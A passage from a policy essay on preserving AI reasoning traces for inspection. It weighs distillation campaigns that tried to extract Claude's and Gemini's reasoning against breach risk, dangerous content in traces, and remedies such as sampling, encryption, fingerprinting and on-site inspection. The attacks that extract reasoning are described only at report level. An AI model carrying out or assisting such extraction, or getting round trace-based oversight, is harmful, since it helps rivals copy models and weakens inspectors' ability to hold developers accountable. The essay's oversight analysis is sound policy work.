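Rivals have tried to obtain models' reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. According to Just Security,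 OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

These companies have a commercial interest in portraying distillation as theft, but the incentive to copy is obvious and the three accounts are consistent. Publishing the traces would make copying easier, though hiding them gives only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues found that a rival can recover much of the training benefit from answers and summaries.

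Copying a model also takes many exchanges. The campaigns that Anthropic and Google described used between 100,000 and 13 million each, while an inspector investigating a declined loan may need only one trace. An inspector could still leak a trace or later work for a competitor, but confidentiality rules can deal with that, as they do for bank examiners. The risk of copying is therefore a strong objection to a public archive but a weak one to confidential inspection.

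*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that businesses using AI in critical applications should have full access to traces. That would help an honest lender, for example, but a rival developer could pose as a customer to get the traces. The developer would therefore need to check who its customers were and limit how many traces each could collect.

### Breaches and dangerous content

An archive of traces would hold in one place what a rival would otherwise have to extract prompt by prompt. At a billion requests a day, it would gain more than 60 times as many traces in a single day as the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. Anyone who stole the archive would also get users' secrets. The SEC removed names and addresses from the CAT partly for this reason, but traces are harder to clean because personal details can appear in any sentence.

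Some traces would be dangerous to publish even with every name removed. If someone asked a model how to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the model might work out part of the method in its trace before refusing. Developers train models to keep such details out of answers. Training them to keep the details out of traces as well would make the traces safer to publish but less useful to an inspector as evidence.

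### What the remedies give up

Each of the available remedies reduces some of these harms at a cost to the evidence.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | What it gives up as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random sample | Cost, loss of privacy | Most individual cases and many rare events |
| Keep traces only for high-risk uses | Cost, loss of privacy | Internal models, and harms that nobody expected |
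| Keep traces only after an incident | Cost, loss of privacy | Whatever the company has already deleted |
| Encrypt traces and separate the keys | Theft, snooping by staff | Easy searching, and everything if a key is lost |
| Give the regulator only fingerprints | Exposure of the text | The text itself, if the company deletes it |
| Inspect on the developer's premises | Copying, leaks | The chance for other people to check the findings |

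Keeping one trace in 1,000 would cut the monthly bill at the end of the first year from $58,000 to $58, but 999 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would have no trace to request. Sampling works better for finding patterns, if they are common. If verbatim copying is as rare as OpenAI's expert found, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would have only about an 11% chance of containing at least one case.

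A duty limited to high-risk uses would still preserve the lending agent's trace. A lender with ten million applications a year could store five years of 2,000-token traces for about $8 a month. But the developer may not know which requests concern loans, so the lender would have to label them. The limit would also exclude models the developer uses only internally.

Requiring developers to preserve traces only after an incident works for harms that people notice at once. A rejected loan applicant may notice much later, because US lenders have 30 days to send the refusal. If the developer deleted traces after 30 days, the applicant's trace could be gone around the time the letter arrived. Keeping all traces for 90 days, and preserving the relevant ones for longer when someone complains, would cost the developer in the example about $14,400 a month. This would still not help applicants who learned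 of the problem a year later.

Encryption can protect both the developer's trade secrets and the applicant's privacy. The developer could encrypt each trace so that opening it took two keys, one held by the lender and one by the developer. The lender couldn't study the model's reasoning, the developer's staff couldn't browse applicants' files, and an inspector could order both to produce their keys. But if either lost its key, the evidence would be unreadable, so an independent body should hold copies of both keys. The inspector would also need to have thousands of files unlocked before searching them for a pattern.

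A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. If the developer fingerprints each trace on the day the model writes it and sends the regulator the code that day, the regulator can later check that nobody has altered the trace. A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a billion would fill 32 gigabytes. The regulator can't reconstruct a trace from its fingerprint, but a fingerprint with no matching trace would reveal a deletion. Adding random characters to each trace before calculating the code would stop someone who stole the fingerprints from identifying short, predictable traces by guessing. The developer could still hide a trace by never sending its fingerprint.

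Inspection on the developer's premises, like METR's at OpenAI, keeps the traces on site. But the developer can see what the inspectors search for, and may control which tools they use and what they can quote. Fingerprints of the traces can partly make up for these limits. An inspector who relied on the line "Assume annual" could take the trace's fingerprint without taking the trace itself. If the lender disputed the finding, a court could order the developer to produce the trace and check it against the fingerprint.
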